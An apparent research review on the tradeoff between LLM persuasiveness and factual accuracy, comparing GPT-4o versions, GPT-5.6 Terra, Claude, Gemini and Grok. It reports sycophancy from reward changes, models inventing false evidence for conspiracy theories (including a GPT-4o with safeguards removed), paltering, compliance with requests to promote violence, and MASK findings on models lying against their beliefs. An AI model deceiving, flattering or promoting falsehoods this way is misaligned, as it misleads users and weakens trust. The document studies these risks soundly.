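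If warmth were the main cause, less accurate persuaders would not make more claims. The warm copies' replies were about 16% shorter than the originals' (734 characters against 877). Accuracy would also fall at equal claim density and outside persuasion, most of all with users who are upset or mistaken.

OpenAI certainly wanted its models to be pleasant to talk to. It reported that internal testers found GPT-4.5 "warm, intuitive, and natural", and it described the March version of GPT-4o in similar terms. But training a model to be pleasant doesn't explain why the March version made so many claims under the information prompt. If the problem is agreeableness, it doesn't explain the March version's greater persuasive effect either. Suppose a model is arguing for free buses, and Ruth says they always bankrupt the council that runs them. A model that tends to agree with her would concede the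 point, which would make it less likely to persuade her. Agreeableness could lower accuracy mainly in conversations with people who already support the policy, where the model might endorse a bad reason for the view it was told to strengthen. Researchers could check the records of the 2025 conversations to see whether the inaccurate claims are concentrated there.

The best-known case of sycophancy in GPT-4o came after the version in the study. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and that together these had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Three days later it began rolling back to the previous version, which was the March one according to its release notes. OpenAI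 described that version as more balanced, so the April episode is not evidence that the March version was sycophantic.

The episode does show how a fall in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress rather than to block releases. The April update did well in the company's other tests, and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI has since said it will treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch.

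Updates aimed at other goals can shift factual scores, but the known shifts are small. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an update for sensitive conversations, reports that wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52% and correct ones fell from 46% to 44% between the August and October 2025 versions. The direction fits the warmth explanation, but the change is much smaller than 12.5 points, a figure that comes from a different measure.

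### Taking an instruction literally

A model that follows instructions better would apply the information prompt more thoroughly, and might run out of facts it knows well. If this explanation is right, information density should rise sharply when someone asks for facts and change little otherwise. Old and new versions should be equally accurate at the same density, and equally accurate on tasks other than persuasion.

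OpenAI announced better instruction-following in the March version of GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 also seems to have improved. In a test where the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 correctly obeyed the developer 76% of the time, against 68% for GPT-4o. Consistent with this, the information prompt raised the number of claims more, and lowered accuracy more, in both newer models than in the August version of GPT-4o.

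But the information prompt cannot account for most of the accuracy gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. If a quarter of the March version's scored conversations used that prompt, which is a high estimate for one of eight prompts, its overall accuracy would be 74%, based on 62% with the information prompt and 78% with the others. The August version was 12.5 points more accurate overall, which would put it at 86.5%. Unless the information prompt made the August version more accurate, that version would also have scored at least 86.5% with the other prompts, at least 8.5 points above the March version. Literal obedience to a request for facts could therefore explain up to about 4 of the 12.5 points.

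A broader version of the explanation is harder to rule out. Every prompt told the model to persuade, and a model that follows instructions better may put more weight on persuading and less on other goals, such as accuracy. This would also lower accuracy at equal density, but only when someone asks the model to persuade.

### Knowledge and factual training

Models also differ in knowledge and in how much they were trained for factual accuracy. A model with more knowledge could make more claims without running out of reliable ones. It should also be more accurate at the same density of claims and score better on factual tests. Among the uniformly chat-tuned models, the larger ones were more accurate, which fits this pattern.

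GPT-4.5 is the obvious commercial model to check, and its general factual accuracy didn't carry over to persuasion. It answered far more questions correctly than GPT-4o on both SimpleQA and PersonQA, yet its claims in the second persuasion experiment were less accurate than those of the August version of GPT-4o. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI ran PersonQA on the latest public update of GPT-4o as of February 2025, which was neither of the versions in the persuasion study. But GPT-4.5's lead on PersonQA was large, at 50 points.

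The two results can differ partly because a factual test fixes the questions, while a model trying to persuade chooses which claims to make. An older model arguing for free buses might mention only that Luxembourg abolished fares. A more knowledgeable model might add the exact rise in passengers, the cost per resident and the effect on car ownership, and get two of those three wrong. Its case would be less accurate even though it would do better on a quiz about buses. High scores on factual tests are therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate when it argues.

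Factual training can also produce worse results from one version to the next. According to the news site AIgazine's summary of OpenAI's figures, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These changes are tiny compared with the differences in persuasion. Weaker knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the March version of GPT-4o, since OpenAI had given the model more recent data in January.

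### Evidence for and against each explanation

The table sets the five explanations against three findings that they should be able to account for.

| Explanation | March GPT-4o made over 25 claims under the information prompt | March GPT-4o was also less accurate under other prompts | GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on factual tests but was less accurate than the August version when persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
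| Human approval | Fits | Fits, if the pressure grew after August 2024 | Fits, if raters miss errors in long arguments |
| Rewarded guessing | Fits | Fits, if later updates encouraged more guessing | Partly fits: GPT-4.5 knew more but declined less often |
| Warmth or agreement | Does not fit | Fits | Unclear: greater knowledge could hide a loss |
| Literal instruction-following | Fits | Does not fit, except in the broader form | Fits |
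| Knowledge or factual training | Fits only if the model knew more | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The approval and guessing explanations fit best, but only under assumptions about OpenAI's training that nobody outside the company can check. Both could also fit almost any result, which is a reason to trust the table less.

An experiment could separate the five by varying one ingredient of post-training at a time. Researchers would start with copies of one open model and give each copy one kind of additional training: human preference ratings, question-answering with or without a penalty for wrong answers, a warm or cold style, instruction-following, or factual accuracy. Each copy would then argue for the same policies twice, once freely and once with an instruction to make exactly ten checkable claims. It would also write neutral briefings on the same policies and answer factual questions,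 with and without permission to decline. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the code for the *Nature* paper, already covers the factual questions by running four leading models through all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about when to decline.

Much of this would need no participants, because fact-checkers can score the text. Researchers could also run a smaller version on the two GPT-4o models themselves, if OpenAI makes both available. If the gap in accuracy closed when each model made ten claims, the newer model's problem would be how many claims it makes. If the gap remained with ten claims but disappeared in the neutral briefings, the instruction to persuade would be responsible. If it also appeared in the briefings, warmth, guessing and approval would all remain possible explanations,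 and researchers would need the open-model copies to tell them apart.

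## Differences among the models of late 2025 and 2026

The newest models in the 2025 study were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Researchers have since tested more than a dozen newer models as persuaders, and at least one is an exception to the tradeoff. Under the information prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had a claim accuracy of 96%, compared with 62% for the March version of GPT-4o. For most of the other new models, there is better evidence about persuasion than about accuracy.

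### Six models against human experts

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments that compared AI and human persuaders. In the first three, UK participants talked with a persuader about one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or a model. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Grok 4.20 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and all had the information prompt.

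The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to competitive debaters, including four world champions. The researchers paid each debater for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions. In these sessions, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

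| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best Prolific workers, chosen by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last two columns add up to an effect of about 13 to 14 points for the AI persuaders. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9.

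The models won largely by writing more. In the first experiment, they averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. Coaching reportedly raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made about 3 before coaching and between 4 and 5 afterwards.

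To test whether volume mattered, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write at the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims fell from about 37 to 12, the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The researchers assigned the limit at random, so it caused the drop in persuasion, but the smaller number of claims may not explain the whole drop because the limit also changed the length and speed of the replies.

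If the lost claims explain the whole fall, each accounted for about 0.17 points, roughly half the 0.3 points per claim in the 2025 study. This suggests that additional claims persuade less once there are many of them. The coached debaters also matched the limited AI with fewer than half as many claims, so persuasion can't depend only on the number of claims.

At these volumes, a model as accurate as a debater still gives people many more false claims. If both are 80% accurate, the model makes about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, while the debater makes less than one on average.

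### How accurate the six models were

Hackenburg and colleagues report that accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. They give the detailed figures in an appendix and don't name the models in either group in the main text.

The six models differed in accuracy even though they all argued about the same ten policies and received the same kind of instruction, so the instruction alone can't determine how accurate a model will be. In the 2025 study, the information prompt lowered the accuracy of the March version of GPT-4o by 16 points. The new results suggest that accuracy under such a prompt depends heavily on the model, and that asking for facts doesn't always lead to a large share of false ones.

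The researchers describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the most persuasive of the six models, and they chose it for the fourth experiment. There, it tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, using concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It raised the share of the bonus donated by 17.2 percentage points over the control group, compared with 6.4 points for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. In a follow-up survey in September 2026, with a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect the effect.

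The main text doesn't specify whether Opus 4.6, the most persuasive of the six models, was one of the accurate ones. If it was, the 2025 pattern doesn't hold at the top of this group. If it wasn't, the pattern looks much the same.

Outside researchers can study the question further using the public data, which include measures computed from the conversations. But they can't recheck most of the claims, because the UK AI Security Institute lets the team share only 24 example transcripts. This is a sensible precaution, since the conversations often contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

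The experiment with limited replies could also help explain the differences. As the previous section discussed, models may become inaccurate when they run out of facts they know well. If so, a model should be more accurate when it makes 12 claims than when it makes 37, and the gap between models should shrink. If a model is just as inaccurate with 12 claims, the problem is how carefully it chooses each one.

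### A fact-check of GPT-5.6 Terra

The clearest accuracy figure for a 2026 model comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), which was designed to test whether people resist a chatbot more when they know its purpose. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults had a conversation of two to six turns with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies taken from the 2025 study. The chatbot was given that study's information prompt word for word. One group saw no label, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions.

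The researchers then ran the 2025 fact-checking procedure on every conversation. The results were:

| Score | Share of 12,681 claims |
|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 70.0% |
| 51 to 89 | 25.7% |
| 50 or below | 4.3% |

Claim accuracy, the share of claims scoring above 50, was 95.7%. In three quarters of the conversations that contained any checkable claims, every claim scored above 50. More than half of the claims that missed this threshold scored exactly 50, so only about 2% of all claims scored below 50.

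That is 34 points better than the March version of GPT-4o under the same prompt. Some of the gap may come from differences between the studies. The fact-checker searched the web in August 2026 instead of spring 2025, and information that was hard to find then may be easy to find now. Rescoring a sample of the 2025 messages would show how much this matters and would cost little.

The choice of policies probably matters less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which the 2025 models had been especially persuasive, and these may have plenty of good evidence behind them. But Terra's accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across the 60 policies, so even on its worst policy it was more accurate than the March GPT-4o was on average under any type of prompt.

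Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss of accuracy. They note that Terra made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the 2025 average of 0.70. That average is a poor comparison because it includes older models and seven prompts that didn't ask for facts. Under the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. Terra made about 8.5, in shorter conversations, and the six models in the expert study made about 37. Terra made few claims compared with other recent models under similar instructions, which may be part of why it was accurate.

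Making fewer claims only partly explains Terra's accuracy. Under the prompts that didn't ask for facts, the March version of GPT-4o made fewer than ten claims per conversation, about as many as Terra, but only 78% of them were accurate, about 18 points below Terra's accuracy. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI's newer models make fewer claims and that each claim is more likely to be accurate.

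Terra's accuracy is compatible with the blog's figures for GPT-5.5, a slightly older OpenAI model that appeared to guess at most factual questions it couldn't answer. GPT-4.5's good results on factual tests were a poor guide to how accurately it argued, and bad results may be a poor guide too.

### How persuasive Terra was

Terra's persuasiveness is harder to estimate. In the group that saw no label, support for the policies rose by 12.6 points from before the conversation to after it. The study had no group that chatted about something unrelated, so this figure isn't a persuasive effect in the sense used here.

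Comparing the three groups gives a better idea of the real effect. Labeling the chatbot as AI made practically no difference. Also showing people the instructions cut the shift by 6.8 points, or about half. The real effect when people didn't see the instructions was therefore at least about 7 points, unless seeing them pushed people below where they would have been without any conversation.

Terra may have been much larger than the models of 2025, but there is no good evidence that it was more persuasive. The 60 policies had average effects between 10.1 and 21.3 points in the original study, after some adjustment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. These effects are partly inflated, because choosing the policies with the highest estimates also selects overestimates. Still, a rise of 12.6 points is unremarkable on policies like these.

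Knowing the chatbot's purpose halved its influence on people. The accuracy of its claims was almost the same in all three groups, between 95.2% and 96.3%, since the chatbot had no information about what each person had seen. Persuasion depends partly on what people know about the persuader, so a difference in persuasion between two studies may not reflect a difference in the models' claims.

### The ranking of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok

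*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is a larger comparison of commercial models, covering seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. It measured persuasion on two American issues, raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, and the models as a group were more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

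The first experiment, in August 2025, compared four models. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, relative to people who saw an unrelated video or a blank page. The last two columns combine both issues.

| Model | Immigration | Minimum wage | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
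| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

These figures look larger than the persuasive effects in the other studies because a person who moves from slightly against a policy to slightly in favour counts fully here but adds only a few points on a 0–100 scale. The margin of error on each figure is about 2 to 3 points, so the order of neighbouring models could easily change in another sample.

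In the 2025 study, the information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight, with an effect 2.26 points higher than the basic prompt. Surprisingly, when Chen and colleagues used the same instruction, it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive by 4.4 points. For the other three models, the gain was under 2 points and could be chance. Across both experiments, the researchers conclude that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT models substantially less persuasive.

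If asking a model for facts makes it less accurate without making it more persuasive, campaigns using that model would have a reason to avoid the prompt even if they didn't care about the truth. They would not face the choice between persuading more and being accurate that the tradeoff usually describes.

It also makes the expert study harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues gave all six models an information-based instruction because it had worked best in 2025. If that instruction makes GPT models less persuasive, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 might have done better with a different one, and part of Claude Opus 4.6's lead may come from the choice of prompt. But the two studies used different issues, countries and versions of GPT, so the benchmark is only a reason to check this.

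Because a Claude model came first in both studies, Claude's accuracy is the most useful figure to compare with its persuasiveness. The benchmark ranks models only on persuasion, so it can't show whether Claude's lead came from better arguments, more claims or more false claims.

### Which side a model argues for

Comparisons of accuracy also depend on what the models argue for. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) studied conversations about the 2024 US presidential election, national elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. It covered 12 models, none newer than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so it can't show whether later models differ.

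Lin and colleagues found that, in all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the political right. A fact-checker that rated one side's sources as less reliable would also produce this gap, even if both sides' claims were equally accurate.

A gap of this kind could distort comparisons between models. For example, if a model's claims were 85% accurate when it argued for left-wing policies and 75% accurate when it argued for right-wing ones, it would score several points lower in a study that mostly gave it right-wing policies than in one that mostly gave it left-wing policies.

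The studies with fact-checks guard against this to different degrees. The 707 issues in the 2025 study were politically balanced. Of the 60 policies that Terra argued for, 27 lean Conservative, 23 lean Labour and 10 lean neither way. The debaters chose the ten policies in the expert study, but all the models argued for the same ten. A political gap could therefore change the average accuracy in that study, but it would change how the models compare only if it were larger for some models than for others.

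### Whether persuasion and accuracy move together

Across the commercial models of 2025, the newer and more persuasive ones tended to be less accurate. Terra clearly shows that newer models can be accurate, but one exception is little evidence about the general tendency. Assessing that tendency requires measuring both persuasiveness and accuracy for several models in the same experiment.

The expert study comes closest, but it has only six models. With so few, the correlation between persuasion and accuracy would have to be stronger than about 0.81, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The models also aren't fully independent, because two come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and a developer is likely to train successive models in similar ways.

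Claim accuracy also varies between measurements of the same model. GPT-4.5's differed by 11 points between two experiments in the 2025 study, so a difference between two models measured in separate studies means little unless it is larger than that. Terra's lead over the March GPT-4o is larger, but few other differences between studies would be.

On current evidence, persuasion and accuracy seem to vary more or less independently from one commercial model to the next. Developers make many choices late in training that could affect either one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a larger gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o than its statistical models predict from 100 times more pre-training computation. If seven months of changes to one product can affect persuasiveness that much, a developer could probably also raise accuracy without losing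 much persuasiveness, or lose accuracy without making the model more persuasive.

This is compatible with a tradeoff within each model, in which prompting the model to be more persuasive makes it less accurate. Terra was tested with only one prompt, which asked it to lead with facts. Without that request, its claims might be 99% accurate, in which case the prompt still lowers accuracy, but by much less than it did for the March version of GPT-4o. Running Terra on the same 60 policies with the basic prompt, and checking its claims in the same way, would show whether the prompt lowers its accuracy.

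## Which models will argue for a false conclusion

As in the simulated trials of Wei and colleagues, a persuader's false claims can come from hallucination, when the model has the wrong information, or from deception, when it has the right answer but argues against it. Claim accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, so a developer can't tell from a low score which problem to fix.

Researchers can distinguish a model's willingness to make false claims from a lack of knowledge by asking it the same question with and without a reason to lie. They can also tell the model to be accurate and measure how much its claims improve, since the instruction adds no knowledge. When the conclusion is false, they can check whether the model agrees to argue for it.

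### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned a model to argue that the theory was true or that it was false, and participants rated the theory again after sending up to ten messages. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a false conclusion.

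The study had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. The figures are therefore changes in ratings from before the conversation to after it, and they include any change that would have happened without the models' arguments. If ratings would have fallen by a point anyway, the models' effect would be a point larger than the figures suggest when they argued for the theories, and a point smaller when they argued against them.

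The accuracy measure is the average score, from 0 to 100, of the checkable claims that supported the model's assigned side, and it also differs from claim accuracy. A claim counts as false if it scored below 40.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version whose safeguards the research organisation FAR.AI had removed by further training, and the second used the standard August 2024 version. In both, the researchers prompted the model to make the most compelling case it could and explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. In the third, they used the standard version again but withdrew that permission and told the model that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments.

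| Version of GPT-4o | Side it argued | Change in belief | Average accuracy score | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | For the theory | +13.6 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| Safeguards removed | Against | −12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Standard | For | +11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Standard | Against | −12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | For | +4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | Against | −11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

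OpenAI's safeguards did almost nothing to stop GPT-4o from promoting the theories. When told to argue for a theory, it did so in 97% of conversations, with or without the safeguards. The safeguards may have helped when it argued against a theory, since the version with them made claims that were about 10 points more accurate.

The standard version was allowed to invent evidence on both sides, but the share of its claims that were false was about five times as high when it argued for the theories as when it argued against them. This is probably because there is plenty of true evidence against a false theory, so a model arguing against one has little need to invent any.

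In the first two experiments, arguing for a theory moved people about as far on average as arguing against it. But in the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders moved people significantly further when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but models did not.

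Participants didn't seem to notice that the case for the theories contained more falsehoods. In the first experiment, those who heard it rated its arguments as slightly stronger (4.11 out of 5, versus 3.84 for the case against), and their trust in AI rose more. Afterwards, a second GPT-4o conversation rebutted the false claims for everyone who had heard the case for a theory. In the second experiment, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to below its starting level. Few people who meet a dishonest chatbot outside a study will get such a correction within minutes from a model with the full transcript.

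### What changed when GPT-4o had to be accurate

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate raised its average score by 18 points when it argued for the theories. Both experiments used the same underlying model, so missing knowledge can't explain the increase. The accuracy gap between the two sides also shrank, from 19.5 points to 4.3.

GPT-4o could therefore tell much of the difference between true and false claims, unless it only switched to safer kinds of claims without recognising any particular claim as false. A person told to be careful might do the same by dropping all precise statistics without knowing which ones are wrong. The number of checkable claims per conversation hardly changed (12.6 in the second experiment and 12.0 in the third), so the model didn't just make far fewer claims. Asking it neutrally about each false claim from the second experiment would settle whether it could recognise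 them as false.

The increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still argued for the theory but kept only 64% of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. The two parts add up approximately:

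0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3

If the model had never switched sides, the increase would have been about 7.6 points, 4.3 less than the original 11.9. Weaker arguments therefore account for a little over half of the fall, and the switching for the rest. Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the switching, which seems too strong given their numbers.

A model can score high on claim accuracy and still leave people believing something false. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. In the third, the most accurate quarter raised it by 5.1 points. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model arguing that NASA faked the Moon landings could truthfully mention that NASA probably erased its original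 tapes of the first landing. A fact-checker would give this claim a high score.

### Four newer models with permission to lie

The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google replaced with Gemini 3.1 Pro while the researchers were still collecting data. All four had the developers' usual safeguards and the prompt that allowed them to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory:

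| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and explicitly refused in 15.6%. People who talked to it ended up believing the theory less, even though it was instructed to convince them. Its 3.6% figure needs careful interpretation, because the measure counts only claims that support the assigned side, and GPT-5.2 probably made few of those.

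The three other models also reduced belief when they argued against the theories, by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini.

Gemini made the largest share of false claims but raised belief the least of the three models that usually complied. Claude raised belief the most, with half Gemini's share of false claims. Gemini's refusals explain some of its smaller effect. If each refusal reduced belief by about 14 points, as GPT-4o's did in the third experiment, then Gemini raised belief by about 20 points when it did argue for the theory, close to Grok and Claude. Three models are too few to tell whether lying made them more persuasive.

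When given the same permission to invent evidence, Grok and Gemini also made false claims much more often than standard GPT-4o. More than 80% of their claims for the theories were false, compared with 22.8% of GPT-4o's. One possible explanation is that the newer models follow instructions more literally, and so may treat permission to invent evidence as an instruction to do so. Literal instruction-following might also have affected GPT-4o in the 2025 study. The newer models also wrote about twice as many words per conversation, and may have run short of true facts that seemed to support the theories.

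In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, which would limit how far a persuasive falsehood spreads.

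### Willingness to persuade on harmful topics

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests models' willingness to persuade without using human participants. One model is told to persuade someone of a statement, a second plays that person, and a third judges whether each message attempts to persuade. The test covers 600 statements, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. It measures only whether the model tries, so a clumsy argument counts as much as a good one. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority view 84% of the time. Costello and colleagues used the same judge to decide whether a model had complied.

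Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and nearly all did on conspiracy theories. The models differed a great deal on statements that encourage serious harm, such as mass murder and human trafficking, but the differences did not follow model size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, refused to argue for almost all of these statements, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are also small, nearly always complied. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests to help someone carry out such acts, but when asked to persuade someone to commit them, it tried in 59 of 100 cases. Its developers had evidently trained it to refuse requests for help with these acts but not requests to promote them.

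FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models in February 2026. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the seriously harmful statements. Both also refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements about undermining human control of AI, where earlier models had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro, however, complied with nearly all the harmful requests, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

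Gemini 3 Pro's compliance depended on how the researchers ran it. When they removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing the task as research and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini still complied 75% of the time. When they changed its reasoning setting, which controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before answering, compliance fell from about 90% at the low setting to about 25% at the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. Compliance also rose and fell across successive releases of Gemini Pro with no clear trend, so a customer can't assume that an update will be at least as cautious as the version it replaces.

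Refusal rates on conspiracy theories also differ between the two test designs. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of the time in FAR.AI's test, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused only about 3% of the time with Costello's participants. GPT-5.1 refused about as often as Opus 4.5 in FAR.AI's test, and GPT-5.2 avoided promoting the theory nearly 80% of the time with Costello's participants. The tests used slightly different model versions, prompts and theories. A developer who wants to know whether a model will promote false theories would therefore have to test it in several ways.

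### Whether larger models are more honest or only better informed

The best-known test of honesty is MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 situations in which a model has a reason to state something false, such as a press statement that would look better with a different number. They first asked each model the factual question several times in neutral terms, and treated consistent answers as its belief. They then put the model in the situation and checked whether its statement matched that belief. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes to get someone to accept it as true.

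Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and reported how often ten of them lied, which ranged from 27% of situations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. When the researchers asked GPT-4o outside the role-play whether it had just lied, its answers agreed with their labels 84% of the time.

Among 27 of the models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation +0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). This suggests that larger models are better informed but not more honest.

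The second correlation is less secure than it looks because the test counts cases where a model has no consistent belief as not lying, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in half of the situations and lies in 60% of those, while a large one has a consistent belief in 90% and lies in half of those. The small model lies in 30% of all situations and the large one in 45%, so the large model looks less honest although it contradicts its beliefs less often. A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, makes the same objection and adds that the scoring rewards models for avoiding the question.

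The post compared MASK scores with scores on three tests of general ability and found positive correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, although the first could easily be due to chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ren and colleagues, because they measured training computation, whereas high scores on ability tests increasingly come from post-training, which is also where developers train for honesty.

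Later scores vary more between developers than between model sizes. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95 out of 100, GPT-4o 60, GPT-4.5 57 and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 56. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which reran the test on 12 models, reports high scores for GPT-5 and its smaller version, and about 48 for two small Gemini 3 models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 88%, while most other models scored about 45%. The 88% covers only cases where the testers could identify what the model knew, so a lack of consistent beliefs can't have inflated it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another such test, in which even models of similar size and accuracy differed in honesty.

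*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports one researcher's attempt to extend the original result to seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with computation, and most of the new models were about as honest as the old downward trend predicted, or less. Two unnamed models were much more honest than the trend predicted and were also among the most accurate. This pattern would be expected if some developers had started training for honesty and others had not.

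A model that scores well on honesty tests may still make false claims when asked to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4 did very well on MASK, but two fifths of the claims Claude Opus 4.6 made for the conspiracy theories were false. These are different models, though, and Costello's prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence, which most of the MASK situations don't. In a different kind of case, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user would misuse the right answer.

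### How much willingness adds to the differences between models

Models differ in how much they change people's belief in a false conclusion mostly because some are more willing than others to argue for it. In Costello's fourth experiment, the change in belief ranged from +23.2 points for Claude to −14.0 for GPT-5.2, a spread of 37 points. Among the three models that usually complied, the spread was 7 points.

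Refusal explains much less about political issues such as free buses. Those are matters of opinion, and models rarely refuse to argue for either side, so refusals probably don't explain the accuracy gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. But a model that agrees to argue can still state things it would deny if asked neutrally, and the experiments with GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Requiring accuracy raised its average score by 18 points when the conclusion was false, but by only 3 points when it was true. The effect is probably somewhere in between for a policy with good evidence on both sides. A difference in willingness to state things the model would otherwise deny could therefore explain part of the 12.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, but the researchers measured accuracy in different ways and tested only the older version on the theories.

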